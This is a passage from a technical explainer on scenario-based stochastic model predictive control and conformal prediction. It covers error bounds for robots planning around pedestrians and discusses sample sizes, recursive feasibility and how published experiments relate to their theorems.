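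The time-average bound can still give the robot a guarantee for the whole run if the target is low enough. With 799 scenarios per step, the average risk is at most 2/800, or 0.25%, at each step and therefore at most 5% over 20 steps. This guarantee is marginal and needs about a twenty-fourth of the scenarios in the earlier calculation. It also relies on two assumptions that a pedestrian may break. The first is that disturbances at different steps are independent, but a person who is veering left will probably keep doing so. The second is that the planning problem has a solution at every step. Schildbach and colleagues assume this without proof, but argue that it is often reasonable in practice, for instance when the controller may soften its constraints.

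### Why the scenarios have to be new each time

A 20-step run that uses 799 new scenarios at each step takes 15,980 recordings. The engineers have 2,000, so they would be tempted to use the same ones at every step.

*Stochastic MPC with Offline Uncertainty Sampling* (Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues, 2016) explains why the theorem no longer applies when the controller reuses its scenarios. The theorem assumes the current state is fixed before the scenarios are drawn. But the current state then depends on the scenarios, because the controller used them to choose all the earlier inputs.

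Their example limits the input to a disk. The sampled constraints form a polygon around the disk, and some of the polygon's corners stick out too far to satisfy the chance constraint. When the state is far from its target, the optimal input is always at a corner. If the controller draws new samples at every step, it picks a different random corner each time, rarely a bad one. With one fixed set of samples, the controller can get stuck at a bad corner and violate the chance constraint at every step.

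### Computing the margins in advance

Fixed samples are safe to reuse if there are enough of them to certify every plan that satisfies the sampled constraints, and not just the cheapest one. It then doesn't matter which plan the optimiser picks or how the state came to depend on the samples. Lorenzen and colleagues derive the number from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension:

N ≥ (5/α)(ln(4/β) + d ln(40/α)).

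For ten variables, α = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, this is about 8,200 samples, compared with about 720 under the quoted bound for drawing new samples at each step. The actual difference is larger because d must now include the state as well as the inputs. But the designer draws these samples only once, before the controller runs, and can delete every redundant constraint, so the optimisation at each step may be much smaller.

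Fixed constraints also make recursive feasibility possible. A controller is recursively feasible if a solution now guarantees a solution at every later step. If the controller draws new scenarios at the next step, the designer can't know in advance whether a solution will exist. With fixed constraints, the designer can compute all the states from which a plan exists, then look among them for a set that some permitted input can always keep the system inside, whatever value the uncertainty takes. An extra constraint requires the controller's first input to lead into this set. Lorenzen and colleagues prove that the controller is then recursively feasible.

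The proof requires the uncertainty to have a known bound and to be independent from step to step. The bound enters only a one-step prediction, so a loose bound reduces performance less than it would in robust MPC. The confidence 1 − β covers all time steps together, but because the samples are drawn only once, a misleading draw affects the controller for as long as it is in use.

*Scenario-Based Probabilistic Reachable Sets for Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Hewing and Zeilinger, 2020) allows disturbances that are unbounded and correlated over time. It splits the state of a linear system into a nominal part, which evolves as if there were no random disturbance, and an error. The planner controls the nominal part, while a simple feedback controller pushes the error back towards zero. The error therefore doesn't depend on the plan, so the designer can simulate it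 beforehand.

The designer draws many disturbance sequences, simulates the error between the true and nominal states for each one, and finds a set for each time step that contains the error with the required probability. This set is called a probabilistic reachable set. Finding it requires solving a small scenario program, which has one variable if the designer only scales a given shape and 14 for an ellipsoid in four dimensions. The planner then keeps the nominal state far enough inside the limits that adding any error from the set does not violate them.

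*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced a way to start each new plan that gives recursive feasibility. The nominal state starts at the value predicted by the previous plan instead of being reset to the measured state. The rest of the previous plan therefore remains valid, and a predefined terminal controller supplies the final input.

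The measured state influences the plan through the cost but doesn't change the constraints. The probability that the state stays within a limit is therefore at least the required value when computed at the start of the run. If a gust has just pushed the system close to a limit, the constraints don't require the next plan to be more cautious.

In one simulation, a crane moved a hanging load through strong, slowly changing wind for 200 steps. The controller used 10,000 sampled wind sequences, and the offline work took a few seconds. Keeping all the sequences for the limits on the crane's position and speed guaranteed that these limits would hold with at least 99.6% probability at each step, with β of about 10⁻⁷. In 10,000 test runs, the lowest rate at any step was 99.98%. The limits on the load's swing had to hold with only 90% probability in each direction, which allowed 820 sequences to be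 discarded. The lowest observed rates were 91.2% and 94.33%. Each plan took about 20 milliseconds to compute.

These figures apply to each step separately. With a 0.4% bound per step, Boole's inequality bounds the probability of breaking a limit during a 200-step run at 80%. The crane therefore has no useful joint guarantee, although the simulated runs almost never broke these limits. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) extends the use of probabilistic reachable sets to nonlinear systems with unbounded noise.

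### Where the scenarios come from when the model is learned

Engineers with a learned predictor can take scenarios from its recorded errors or from a model that generates them.

A controller that uses recorded errors adds whole error sequences to the current forecast, as in the previous section, which preserves the dependence between successive errors. Under the conditions given there, the certificate applies to real errors, but only a limited number of recorded sequences is available.

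A generator, such as a neural network that outputs a distribution over the pedestrian's future paths, has no such limit. It can draw thousands of new paths at every step, based on what this pedestrian has just done. That solves the problem of reused scenarios, but the probability in the theorem is now the probability under the generator's distribution. For example, scenarios drawn from Social-LSTM would fall outside its 99% ellipses 1% of the time, whereas real pedestrians did so about 11% of the time in the tests described earlier. Drawing more scenarios would make the certificate more precise about the network's distribution but would not close this gap.

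The same issue arises when the robot's own dynamics are uncertain. *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (Micheli and Lygeros, 2022) considers a linear system whose coefficients come from data. Each scenario uses a different plausible model, drawn together with a disturbance sequence, rather than the single best estimate. The goal is a plan that fails with probability at most ε₁ for all but a fraction ε₂ of the plausible models.

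To guarantee that at most a fraction ε₁ of the models have a failure probability above ε₂, it is enough to limit the overall failure probability, across models and disturbances together, to ε₁ε₂. For example, if more than 5% of the models had a failure probability above 5%, the average over all models would be above 0.25%. A designer who certifies an overall limit of 0.25% therefore also gets the two-level guarantee for 5% and 5%, and for any other pair whose product is 0.25%. This requires a much larger sample. For ten variables and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit formula gives 19,053 scenarios, compared with 953 for an overall limit of 5%. Micheli and Lygeros note that the bound is generally not tight.

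The real system has one set of coefficients, however. The distribution over models describes what the engineers believe after seeing the data, and they may obtain it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly refitting the model to resampled data. Micheli and Lygeros assume that the true system belongs to their model family. Even then, the guarantee allows a fraction ε₂ of models to fail more often, and the true one could be among them. If the identification method understates the uncertainty, the models are too alike and the certificate is too optimistic.

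Both approaches let the designer fix the number of scenarios in advance only if the problem is convex. *Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Latent Force Models* (2022) applies scenario MPC to nonlinear dynamics and notes that no formula linking the number of scenarios to the violation probability was available for such systems. The 2018 extension to non-convex problems gives a bound, but only after the solver has found a plan. In a controller that replans several times a second, the strength of the guarantee is therefore known only after each plan is computed, which leaves little time to improve it.

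### Scenario-based data-enabled predictive control

A recent controller uses recorded errors but no explicit model. Data-enabled predictive control relies on a result by Jan Willems and co-workers: if a linear system is free of noise and the recorded inputs are varied enough, every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of pieces of one long recording. The optimiser chooses the weights, which determine both the planned inputs and the predicted outputs. Noise in the recording makes the predictions wrong, and the basic method includes no margin for these errors.

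Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, build scenarios from past prediction errors. They first run a basic controller and store the difference between each one-step prediction and the measured output. At every step, the scenario-based controller creates each scenario by drawing stored errors at random, one for each step of the horizon, and adding them to the predicted outputs. The plan must keep the outputs within their limits in all the scenarios.

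Successive errors may be correlated, so the analysis assumes that the errors are stationary (their distribution doesn't change over time) and that errors more than M steps apart are independent. Storing only every (M + 1)th error then gives independent samples. When no plan satisfies the output limits, the controller may widen them at a large penalty, so the planning problem always has a solution. The certificate then applies to the widened limits. For a robot near a pedestrian, the certified distance would be smaller than the one the engineers specified.

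The method was tested in simulation on a linear model of a Boeing 747, controlling its speed and climb rate, and on a nonlinear system of two connected water tanks. Targets were set at the edge of the permitted range to provoke violations.

| Test near the limits | Violations, basic controller | Violations, with scenarios | Scenarios used | Scenarios the bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747, constant noise | 82 | 0 | 50 | 19,497 |
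| Boeing 747, changing noise and wind | 97 | 11 | 25 | no bound applies |
| Two tanks | 397 | 40 | 20 | 3,797 |

The 82 violations occurred within 200 steps. The basic controller had no margin and steered toward the limit, so noise alone was bound to push it over often, and almost any margin would have helped. In the constant-noise test, the aircraft followed its targets less closely, and its typical speed error rose from 0.74 to 1.08 feet per second. The tanks followed their targets better because the stored errors also corrected a systematic bias in the predictions.

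The theorem does not cover these results because the experiments used far fewer scenarios than it requires. The requirement is large because each weight counts as a variable, and there are 961 weights for the aircraft and 176 for the tanks. Zieglmeier and colleagues present the small number of scenarios they used as evidence that the bound is conservative. This is plausible, but the controller they tested still has no certificate.

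Even with enough scenarios, the certificate would apply to errors drawn from the stored collection, not to the next real error. A designer could cover the whole collection without a theorem by tightening each output limit by the largest stored error in that direction. The average bound from the previous section, d/(N + 1), applies to the next real error. With 400 independent stored errors and d = 1, the chance that the next one exceeds the largest is at most 1/401 for a given output and direction. This requires that errors have the same distribution in operation as during recording, when a different controller chose the inputs.

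An adaptive version replaces old errors with new ones while the controller runs. It produced the results for changing noise and for the tanks. When the noise grew, violations increased until new errors had replaced the old ones, which took less time with a smaller collection. The theorem does not apply to this version because the errors are no longer stationary, and Zieglmeier and colleagues leave its guarantees to future work.

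## How does conformal prediction turn a predictor's past errors into an error bound?

When the margin is the largest stored error, the number of stored errors sets the failure probability. Conformal prediction instead lets the engineers choose the failure probability, and a formula then determines which error in the sorted list to use as the margin.

The original version, full conformal prediction, is too slow for a neural network. To decide whether a possible next position belongs in the prediction region, the engineers would have to add it to the data as if it had occurred, retrain the network, and check whether its error ranks among the largest. They would have to repeat this for every possible position. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, promote a cheaper alternative called split conformal prediction, which trains the predictor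 only once:

1. Divide the recordings into a training set and a calibration set. Fit the predictor to the training set and don't change it afterwards.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, for example the distance between the forecast and actual positions one second ahead.
3. Compute the score of each of the N calibration trajectories and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score with rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold C. If k is greater than N, C is infinite.

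The prediction region for a new pedestrian is the disk of radius C around the forecast, and it contains the actual position with probability at least 1 − α. With N = 2,000 recorded pedestrians and α = 5%, (N + 1)(1 − α) is 1,900.95, so C is the 1,901st smallest error, and only 99 of the recorded errors are larger.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses only the order of the scores. Let R be the new pedestrian's score. The engineers fixed the predictor before they used the calibration set, so all N + 1 trajectories go through the same calculation, and their scores are exchangeable because the trajectories are. If no two scores are equal, R is equally likely to be the smallest of the N + 1 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. R is at most C exactly when its rank among all N + 1 is at most k. Therefore

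P{R ≤ C} = k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only increase this probability, because the region still contains a position whose score equals C.

For the robot, the probability is 1,901/2,001, or 95.002%. Rounding up adds less than one to the rank, so without ties the probability exceeds the target by less than 1/(N + 1). The N + 1 in the formula accounts for the new pedestrian, which matters when data are scarce. With 20 calibration trajectories, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th-smallest error, which a new error exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal rank is 20, and a new error exceeds the 20th-smallest error with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. These probabilities are marginal, meaning averaged over calibration sets.

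The proof does not require the predictor to be accurate. Suppose the network always forecasts that the pedestrian will stand still. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 3.5 metres from that forecast after 2.5 seconds. The calibration pedestrians will have walked about as far, so the threshold will be at least about 3.5 metres. The disk will still contain the next pedestrian's position 95% of the time, but the robot will probably have no room to pass. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even a score of pure random noise gives a valid region, a random selection of the possible outcomes large enough to reach the required coverage. Better training makes the regions smaller without changing the guarantee.

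Lei and colleagues train on half the data and calibrate on the other half, but suggest a larger training share for complicated models. The division is random, so a different one would give a different region. Engineers could reduce this randomness by dividing the data several times and keeping only the positions that lie in every region, but each region would then have to meet a stricter target. Lei and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the combined region is wider than the region from a single division, and they recommend dividing once.

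### Why the unit is a whole trajectory

Each of the 2,000 walks has 20 errors, one per time step, for a total of 40,000. Errors at different time steps are not exchangeable. Forecasts usually get worse further ahead, so the error at step 20 is more likely to rank near the top than the error at step 1. A single threshold taken from the sorted list of all 40,000 errors would therefore be too large for the early steps and too small for the late ones.

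The walks themselves are exchangeable, so Lindemann and colleagues calibrate each step separately in their planning method. For step 7, they take the step-7 error from each calibration walk as its score and use these scores to find the threshold. They do the same for the other steps and combine the results with Boole's inequality. A 5% target over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step. The rank is then 2,001 × 0.9975, rounded up, so each threshold is the 1,996th of 2,000 sorted errors, and only four recorded pedestrians had a larger error at that step.

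Calafiore points out that the engineers can divide the 5% over the steps in any proportion, no matter how the errors depend on each other. For example, they could allow 0.1% at each of the first ten steps and 0.4% at each of the last ten, which would use the 1,999th and 1,993rd errors. This reduces the late margins, which are usually the largest, and increases the early ones. For the marginal guarantee to hold, the engineers must choose the division before they see the calibration errors.

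Calafiore also gives a sharper rule for independent errors, but it would raise the robot's limit only from 0.25% to 0.256% per step. Boole's inequality is therefore too conservative almost entirely because errors cluster in time.

A threshold this far out in the tail also needs a minimum amount of data, because its rank must not exceed N. This requires N to be at least (1 − α)/α, where α is the value used for that threshold. At 0.25% per step, the minimum is 399 trajectories, and with fewer, every margin would be infinite.

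### One score for the whole run

Boole's inequality is unnecessary if each trajectory has only one score. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a score based on the largest error over all the time steps. If the largest error is below the threshold, the errors at all 20 steps are too, so one calibration at α = 5% covers the whole run. The threshold is the 1,901st smallest score instead of the 1,996th, and 19 trajectories are enough for a finite threshold.

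The same score can cover several pedestrians, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*. It can also cover all the forecasts that a replanning robot makes during the run. At the start, the robot forecasts 20 future positions, one step later it forecasts the remaining 19, and so on, which makes 210 forecasts. The minimum number of calibration trajectories for a 5% target over the whole run is:

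| What the bound must cover | Number of forecasts | Separate thresholds | One score per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, forecast once | 20 | 399 | 19 |
| Three pedestrians, forecast once | 60 | 1,199 | 19 |
| One pedestrian, new forecasts at every step | 210 | 4,199 | 19 |

The engineers could not get finite margins for the last case from separate thresholds with their 2,000 trajectories. Nineteen trajectories meet the formal requirement but are too few in practice, because the actual failure probability would vary widely between calibration sets.

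### Scaling the errors

The largest unscaled error nearly always comes from one of the last steps, so a threshold that suits step 20 also applies to step 1. If that threshold is 1.2 metres, the robot must allow for a 1.2-metre error an eighth of a second ahead, although a pedestrian walks less than 20 centimetres in that time.

Cleaveland and colleagues therefore multiply each error by a weight before taking the maximum:

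R = max(w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w₂₀e₂₀),

where e_t is the distance between forecast and actual position at step t. If R is at most C, then every e_t is at most C/w_t, so C/w_t is the margin at step t. A small weight on the late steps gives them a large margin and keeps them from determining the margins of the early ones.

Any positive weights give a valid guarantee, as long as the engineers choose them without using the calibration trajectories, which set the threshold. Weights fitted to those trajectories would suit them better than a new trajectory, so its score would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration scores.

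Cleaveland and colleagues set aside some of the calibration trajectories and choose the weights that minimise the 95th percentile of R on them. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, since otherwise the optimiser could set them all to zero and make R zero. They prove that if no error is exactly zero, every optimal weight is positive, so every margin is finite.

This optimisation problem is hard to solve for two reasons. First, expressing the maximum requires a yes-or-no variable for every step of every trajectory, to mark the step with the largest weighted error. Cleaveland and colleagues drop these variables and require only that R be at least as large as each weighted error. They prove that the optimal value stays the same, because making R larger than necessary can't lower its percentile. Second, the percentile is the solution of a small optimisation problem. They replace that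 problem with its optimality conditions, some of which require the product of two variables to be zero. The result is called a linear complementarity program. With 50 trajectories and 20 steps, it took 0.2 seconds to solve on average, compared with 0.5 seconds for the version with yes-or-no variables.

One test of the method used simulated pedestrians, with Social-LSTM forecasting their paths 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds, ahead. It used 50 calibration trajectories to fit the weights and another 596 to set the threshold. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the regions contained the pedestrian's whole path 95.6% of the time, close to the 95% target. Using a separate threshold for each step and combining them with Boole's inequality raised coverage to 99.5%, but the regions were much larger.

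Some of that excess is due to the small calibration set. With 646 trajectories or slightly fewer, the threshold at each step for a 0.25% risk is the largest error recorded at that step. A new error has about a 0.15% chance of exceeding that threshold, and these chances add up to about 3% over 20 steps. But only about 0.55% of the test pedestrians left the regions at any point, so those who did must have been outside them for about six steps on average. Boole's inequality counts each of those steps as a separate failure.

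In a second test, the network forecast the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps. Coverage was 95.3% with the single score and 99.3% with separate thresholds, but the single score shrank the regions less than it had for pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, which widens the gap between the 95th percentile and the more extreme percentiles that separate thresholds use. Increasing the number of trajectories used to fit the weights from 100 to 400, out of 1,000, made the regions slightly smaller but left fewer for computing the threshold, and the standard deviation of the coverage across trials rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

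Yu and colleagues avoid both the optimisation and the extra data by dividing each error by the largest error at the same step in the training set. Suppose these largest errors are 0.1 metres at step 1 and 1.5 metres at step 20, and the 1,901st score is 0.8. Multiplying each largest error by 0.8 gives margins of 0.08 metres and 1.2 metres. Errors on training data tend to be smaller than errors on new data, but this does not affect the guarantee. If they are too small by the same factor at every step, the threshold rises by that factor and the margins stay the same.

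Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on temperature forecasts for two rooms. Their scaling method took 0.007 seconds and their implementation of the optimisation took 2.82 seconds, with regions of similar shape. Engineers do this calculation before the robot starts, so a few seconds hardly matter. Their stronger argument is that, with long horizons and many agents, the optimisation may take too long or miss the best solution. The scaling method is sensitive to outliers, because a single odd training trajectory can inflate the margin at one step. The guarantee would still hold, but the robot would keep a greater distance than it needs to.

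### Regions that adapt to the situation

These margins depend on the time step but not on the pedestrian. Someone walking straight along an empty path gets the same disks as someone weaving through a crowd, although the second person is harder to predict.

The engineers can make the regions adapt by including the network's estimate of its uncertainty in the score. Angelopoulos and Bates describe dividing each error by u(x), where x is what the robot has observed so far and u is any estimate of how difficult the forecast is. For example, u could be the standard deviation that the network outputs, or the disagreement between several networks. The margin is then C × u(x), which is larger when the forecast is more difficult.

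The estimate does not need to be accurate. Social-LSTM's 99% ellipses, for example, were too small in the tests described earlier. If the engineers use distance from the forecast, divided by the size of the ellipse, as the score, calibration enlarges all the ellipses by the same factor until they contain 99% of outcomes on average. The inner ellipses were already too large, so the engineers would need a different factor for each target probability. Angelopoulos and Bates note that such estimates do not necessarily scale properly with α.

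They prefer quantile regression where possible, which trains the network to output percentiles directly, such as the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the pedestrian's sideways position. The score is the distance from the actual position to the nearest end of this interval, and is negative if the position is inside. Calibration then moves both ends outwards by C, or inwards if C is negative. For a whole run, the engineers could scale these scores as before and take the largest over all steps and both coordinates. Yu and colleagues note that other scores can produce ellipsoids or several separate regions. Separate regions would suit a pedestrian who is about to go either left or right.

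### Coverage averaged over situations

The 95% is an average over all the pedestrians the robot might meet. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the region always contains the outcome for the first group and never does for the second, its overall coverage is 90%. If one pedestrian in 20 is a running child whose path the network always gets wrong, the robot's 5% guarantee could hold even though every running child leaves the region.

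Conditional coverage would rule this out by requiring at least 95% coverage in every situation x. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can achieve this without assumptions about the distribution. Lei and colleagues explain that finite regions can do so only under additional assumptions about both the data and the predictor. No two pedestrians have exactly the same history, so the calibration set has no repeated observations of any one situation. Without assumptions, errors in one situation could be much larger than in similar ones. Lei and colleagues prove approximate conditional coverage for large samples, but they assume that the predictor converges to the true average outcome and that the remaining noise is the same in every situation. Pedestrians in a crowd are unlikely to satisfy the second condition.

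The engineers can meet a weaker requirement by dividing the pedestrians into groups and calibrating each group separately, which guarantees 95% coverage within each one. Each group then needs enough calibration data of its own. If 100 of the 2,000 recorded pedestrians are running children, the single-score threshold for children is the 96th smallest of their 100 scores. Separate thresholds for the 20 steps would need at least 399 children, so with only 100 the margins would be infinite. The robot must also be able to tell which group a pedestrian belongs to when it makes the forecast. It can recognise a running child, but it can't use a group such as "people who are about to turn" because it doesn't yet know who will turn.

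Adaptive regions often reduce the differences in coverage between groups, but they do not guarantee coverage within each one. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each group on held-out test data and looking at the lowest figure. When the important groups are not known in advance, they suggest grouping the test cases by region size. If small regions miss more often than large ones, the network is overconfident about the cases it treats as easy. These checks also need data. Of 500 test trajectories, about 25 would be of running children, which is enough to show that the regions miss every child but not to distinguish 95% coverage from 90%.

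## How are conformal error bounds used in a predictive controller?

Calibration produces one threshold for each forecast the robot will make. The 2023 planning method of Lindemann and colleagues adds each threshold to the distance the robot must keep for that forecast.

They express safety as a function c(x, y) of the robot's position x and the pedestrian's position y. The robot is safe when c is zero or more. For the half-metre rule, the function is

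c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5.

The planner doesn't know where the pedestrian will be, so it uses the forecast ŷ and requires

c(x, ŷ) ≥ L·C.

Here C is the conformal threshold, and L is the Lipschitz constant of c, the most c can change when the pedestrian's position changes by one metre. For a distance constraint, L is 1, so the robot has to stay at least 0.5 + C metres from the forecast position. If the forecast is off by at most C, c is at most L·C lower at the pedestrian's actual position than at the forecast position, so it is still at least zero.

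The function c can also describe other tasks. If a robot must stay within two metres of a person it is guiding, c(x, y) = 2 − ‖x − y‖, and the constraint keeps the robot within 2 − C metres of the person's forecast position. With several pedestrians, c uses the distance to the nearest one, and the score is the largest forecast error among them.

Because the problem is not convex, Lindemann and colleagues use a general nonlinear solver, which may stop at a local optimum. This can make the route slower but not less safe, since the safety argument depends only on the plan satisfying the constraints.

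### Following one plan or replanning

In the open-loop case, the robot plans all 20 steps at the start and follows that plan without using new observations. The plan relies on 20 separately calibrated thresholds, one for each forecast made at step 0. With a probability of at least 95%, all 20 forecast errors stay within their thresholds, which makes the plan safe at every step. This result, the open-loop theorem, requires the planning problem to have a solution only at the start. The resulting path is cautious because forecasts for the last steps are poor, so their thresholds are large, and the robot can't correct its path on the way.

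The closed-loop theorem covers a robot that replans at every step. It gives the same 95% guarantee for the whole run if the planning problem has a solution at every step.

The closed-loop proof uses only the one-step forecasts. The robot's position at step 8 results from the input it chose at step 7, and the plan made at step 7 kept that position far enough from where the network predicted the pedestrian would be one step later. The robot will replace the positions it planned for step 9 onward. A run is therefore safe whenever all 20 one-step forecasts, made at steps 0 to 19, miss by no more than their thresholds.

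The one-step thresholds can be small because a pedestrian moves less than 20 centimetres in one time step, but the margin for a position 20 steps ahead may be more than a metre.

The closed-loop safety proof does not use the longer-range thresholds, so engineers could calibrate them to 5% or 20% per step instead of 0.25% without affecting the theorem. These thresholds matter because they keep the robot from steering into a position where, one step later, no permitted input maintains the required distance.

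### The two conditions

Both theorems rely on the earlier assumption that the robot's motion does not affect the pedestrian. If the pedestrian reacts to the robot, the forecast errors during the run may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration errors. In that case, the thresholds are no longer guaranteed to bound the forecast errors with the intended probability.

Where this condition does hold, it also makes testing easier. The recorded pedestrians would have walked the same way whatever the robot did, so engineers can run the controller against held-out recordings and count the violations and the steps at which the planner found no solution.

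A run can be unsafe only if a one-step error exceeds its threshold or the planner fails to find a solution at some step. The probability of an unsafe run is therefore at most 5% plus the probability that the planner fails during the run. If the planner fails in 3% of runs, the bound is 8%.

Lindemann and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume the controller can find a solution at every step when the pedestrian's position at the end of the planning horizon changes little from one step to the next. The thresholds for a given moment also tend to shrink as it approaches, which makes a plan easier to continue. If the horizon is very short, the robot detects a blocked path too late, but if it is very long, large margins on distant forecasts may cause the robot to take a detour.

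### Tests with simulated pedestrians

The numbers in the running example come from their first experiment, in 2023. The pedestrians were simulated with ORCA, an algorithm that moves agents so that they avoid each other. With 2,000 calibration trajectories and a target failure rate of 5%, 498 of the 500 test trajectories stayed inside all 20 regions computed at the start, a failure rate of 0.4%. Errors that cluster within the same runs would produce such a gap between the target and observed rates.

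They also compared the cost of the two ways of using the regions. The cost was the sum of the squared speeds, so a low cost means a short and gentle path. Over the 500 test trajectories, the average cost was 414 for the robot that kept to its first plan and 367.1, or 11% less, for the one that replanned.

In the second experiment, a car in the CARLA driving simulator had to cross an intersection while four pedestrians walked between random points at random speeds. The car replanned twice a second for 30 seconds (60 steps), looking five seconds ahead each time. It could not plan the whole run at once because the margins for the late steps left no path.

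The replanning car violated the distance constraint once in 100 test runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% (at 95% confidence), so the result is compatible with the 5% target but doesn't show that the controller is much safer than that. The one-step errors stayed within their thresholds 99.985% of the time, above the calibrated level of 99.83%.

Lindemann and colleagues present the result as confirmation of the closed-loop theorem, but the controller they ran differs from the one in the theorem in four ways:

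- They divided the 5% over 30 steps, although the run had 60. At that level, Boole's inequality gives a bound of 10% for the whole run. Their 1,500 calibration trajectories would have been just enough for 60 steps, with every threshold equal to the largest recorded error.
- The thresholds for forecasts a given number of steps ahead were similar throughout the run, so they used the smallest of them at every step. At most steps the margin was therefore slightly smaller than the calibration required. The largest one would have preserved the guarantee.
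- They added slack variables, which let the optimiser give up part of the margin at a penalty. The problem then always has a solution, but the solution may not keep the full distance.
- The car in CARLA does not move exactly as the planner's simplified vehicle model predicts, whereas the theorem assumes that it does.

The experiment is therefore evidence that a practical variant works well in one simulated scene. The 5% guarantee does not apply to it.

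*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) has a far stricter target than the earlier test. It uses conformal sets around the predicted joints of a person working near a robot. The comparison method follows the safety standard ISO 13855, starting from the person's last estimated pose and assuming that every joint may move in any direction at up to two metres per second. The conformal sets had a median volume 7.6 times smaller, which leaves the robot much more room to work.

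The comparison used a confidence level of 99.99%, which allows one miss in 10,000. On recorded test data, the person was outside the predicted set 1.6 times in 10,000. A marginal guarantee permits such a small excess for a single calibration set. A finite threshold at 99.99% needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. A typical motion-capture dataset contains far fewer people than that, so the calibration set must include repeated cases from the same people, which are not independent. The test did not measure how often a working robot touched someone.

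### Keeping the planning problem solvable

The slack variables in the CARLA experiment avoid infeasibility by weakening the constraint. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) keeps the constraint intact and proves that a solution exists at every step if one exists at the start.

The problem arises because forecasts change. At step 0, the robot plans to be at a certain spot at step 20, and the forecast for step 20 puts the pedestrian well away from it. At step 2, a new forecast for step 20 puts the pedestrian closer, and the spot now lies inside the forbidden disk. If the robot has to reach that spot, the planner has no solution, even though the original plan may still be safe.

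Their controller plans to the end of the task at every step, so the horizon shrinks from 20 steps to 19, 18 and so on. It also keeps all the earlier forecasts for each future moment, together with their thresholds. A planned position is acceptable if it is at least 0.5 + C metres from any one of these forecasts, using the threshold that belongs to that forecast:

max { c(x_τ, ŷ_{τ|s}) − L·C_{τ|s} } ≥ 0, taken over s = 0, …, t.

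Here x_τ is the robot's planned position at step τ, ŷ_{τ|s} is the forecast for step τ made at step s, C_{τ|s} is its threshold, and t is the current step.

Satisfying only one of the constraints is enough if every forecast made during the run misses by no more than its threshold. The pedestrian is then inside all the disks at once, so clearing any one disk avoids the pedestrian.

This argument requires a 95% probability that all 210 forecasts of the run are accurate at once. The one-step guarantee of Lindemann and colleagues is too weak for this. Stamouli and colleagues therefore calibrate a single score per trajectory, the largest scaled error over all the forecasts, as Yu and colleagues do for one-step forecasts.

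The controller is recursively feasible because each new forecast adds another way to satisfy the constraint and removes none, so the set of acceptable positions for each future step never shrinks. After the robot applies the first input of its plan, the remaining inputs still lead through acceptable positions and form a valid plan for the next step, and so on until the end of the run. This holds only if the robot moves exactly as its model predicts, since otherwise the remaining inputs would start from the wrong position.

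Old forecasts can make the controller unsafe when a threshold fails. Suppose the forecast from step 0 puts the pedestrian far to the right at step 20, but by step 10 the pedestrian has crossed to the left. If the two disks, including the half metre, no longer overlap, every position lies outside at least one of them, so the constraint allows the robot to go anywhere, including straight at the pedestrian. This can happen only in the runs that the guarantee already counts as failures, at most 5% on average. A designer could have the robot brake whenever the disks do not overlap, without affecting the 95% guarantee.

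A 2024 simulation compared the controller of Lindemann and colleagues with a newer one. A robot had 20 steps to get within five centimetres of a target in each direction while avoiding three pedestrians simulated with ORCA. The allowed failure probability was 10%, and calibration used 610 trajectories. The controller of Lindemann and colleagues classified the target position as safe at step 0 but unsafe at step 2, and had no solution from then on. The newer controller found a solution at every step. The comparison used a single test trajectory, so it shows that infeasibility can occur but not how often.

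Of 1,000 test trajectories, 973 stayed inside the new regions and 984 inside the older ones, and Stamouli and colleagues conclude that the new regions are tighter. The new regions' 97.3% coverage is surprising, because regions calibrated to 90% with a single score should contain close to 90% of trajectories. With samples of this size, the result would normally vary by only one or two percentage points. One possible explanation is that the count covered only some of the 210 forecasts.

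A newer controller checks safety after planning. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, treat the conformal margins as penalties in the optimisation, so that large margins can't leave the planner without a solution. A separate step then tests the whole plan against the full margins:

1. If the plan keeps the required distance from every tracked pedestrian at every step of the horizon, the robot applies its first input.
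2. If not, the controller tests a small library of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while turning, and chooses among those that pass.
3. If none passes, the robot brakes, and the controller records that it had no certified action unless the braking manoeuvre itself passes the test.

When a controller updates its conformal thresholds during operation, the guarantee bounds the long-run fraction of steps with a failure, not the probability that a run fails. That fraction is at most the sum of the target, a term that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, and the fraction of steps at which the tracker missed a relevant pedestrian or the controller had no certified action. With a 5% target, no certified action at 4% of steps and a missed pedestrian at another 2%, the long-run bound would be 11%.

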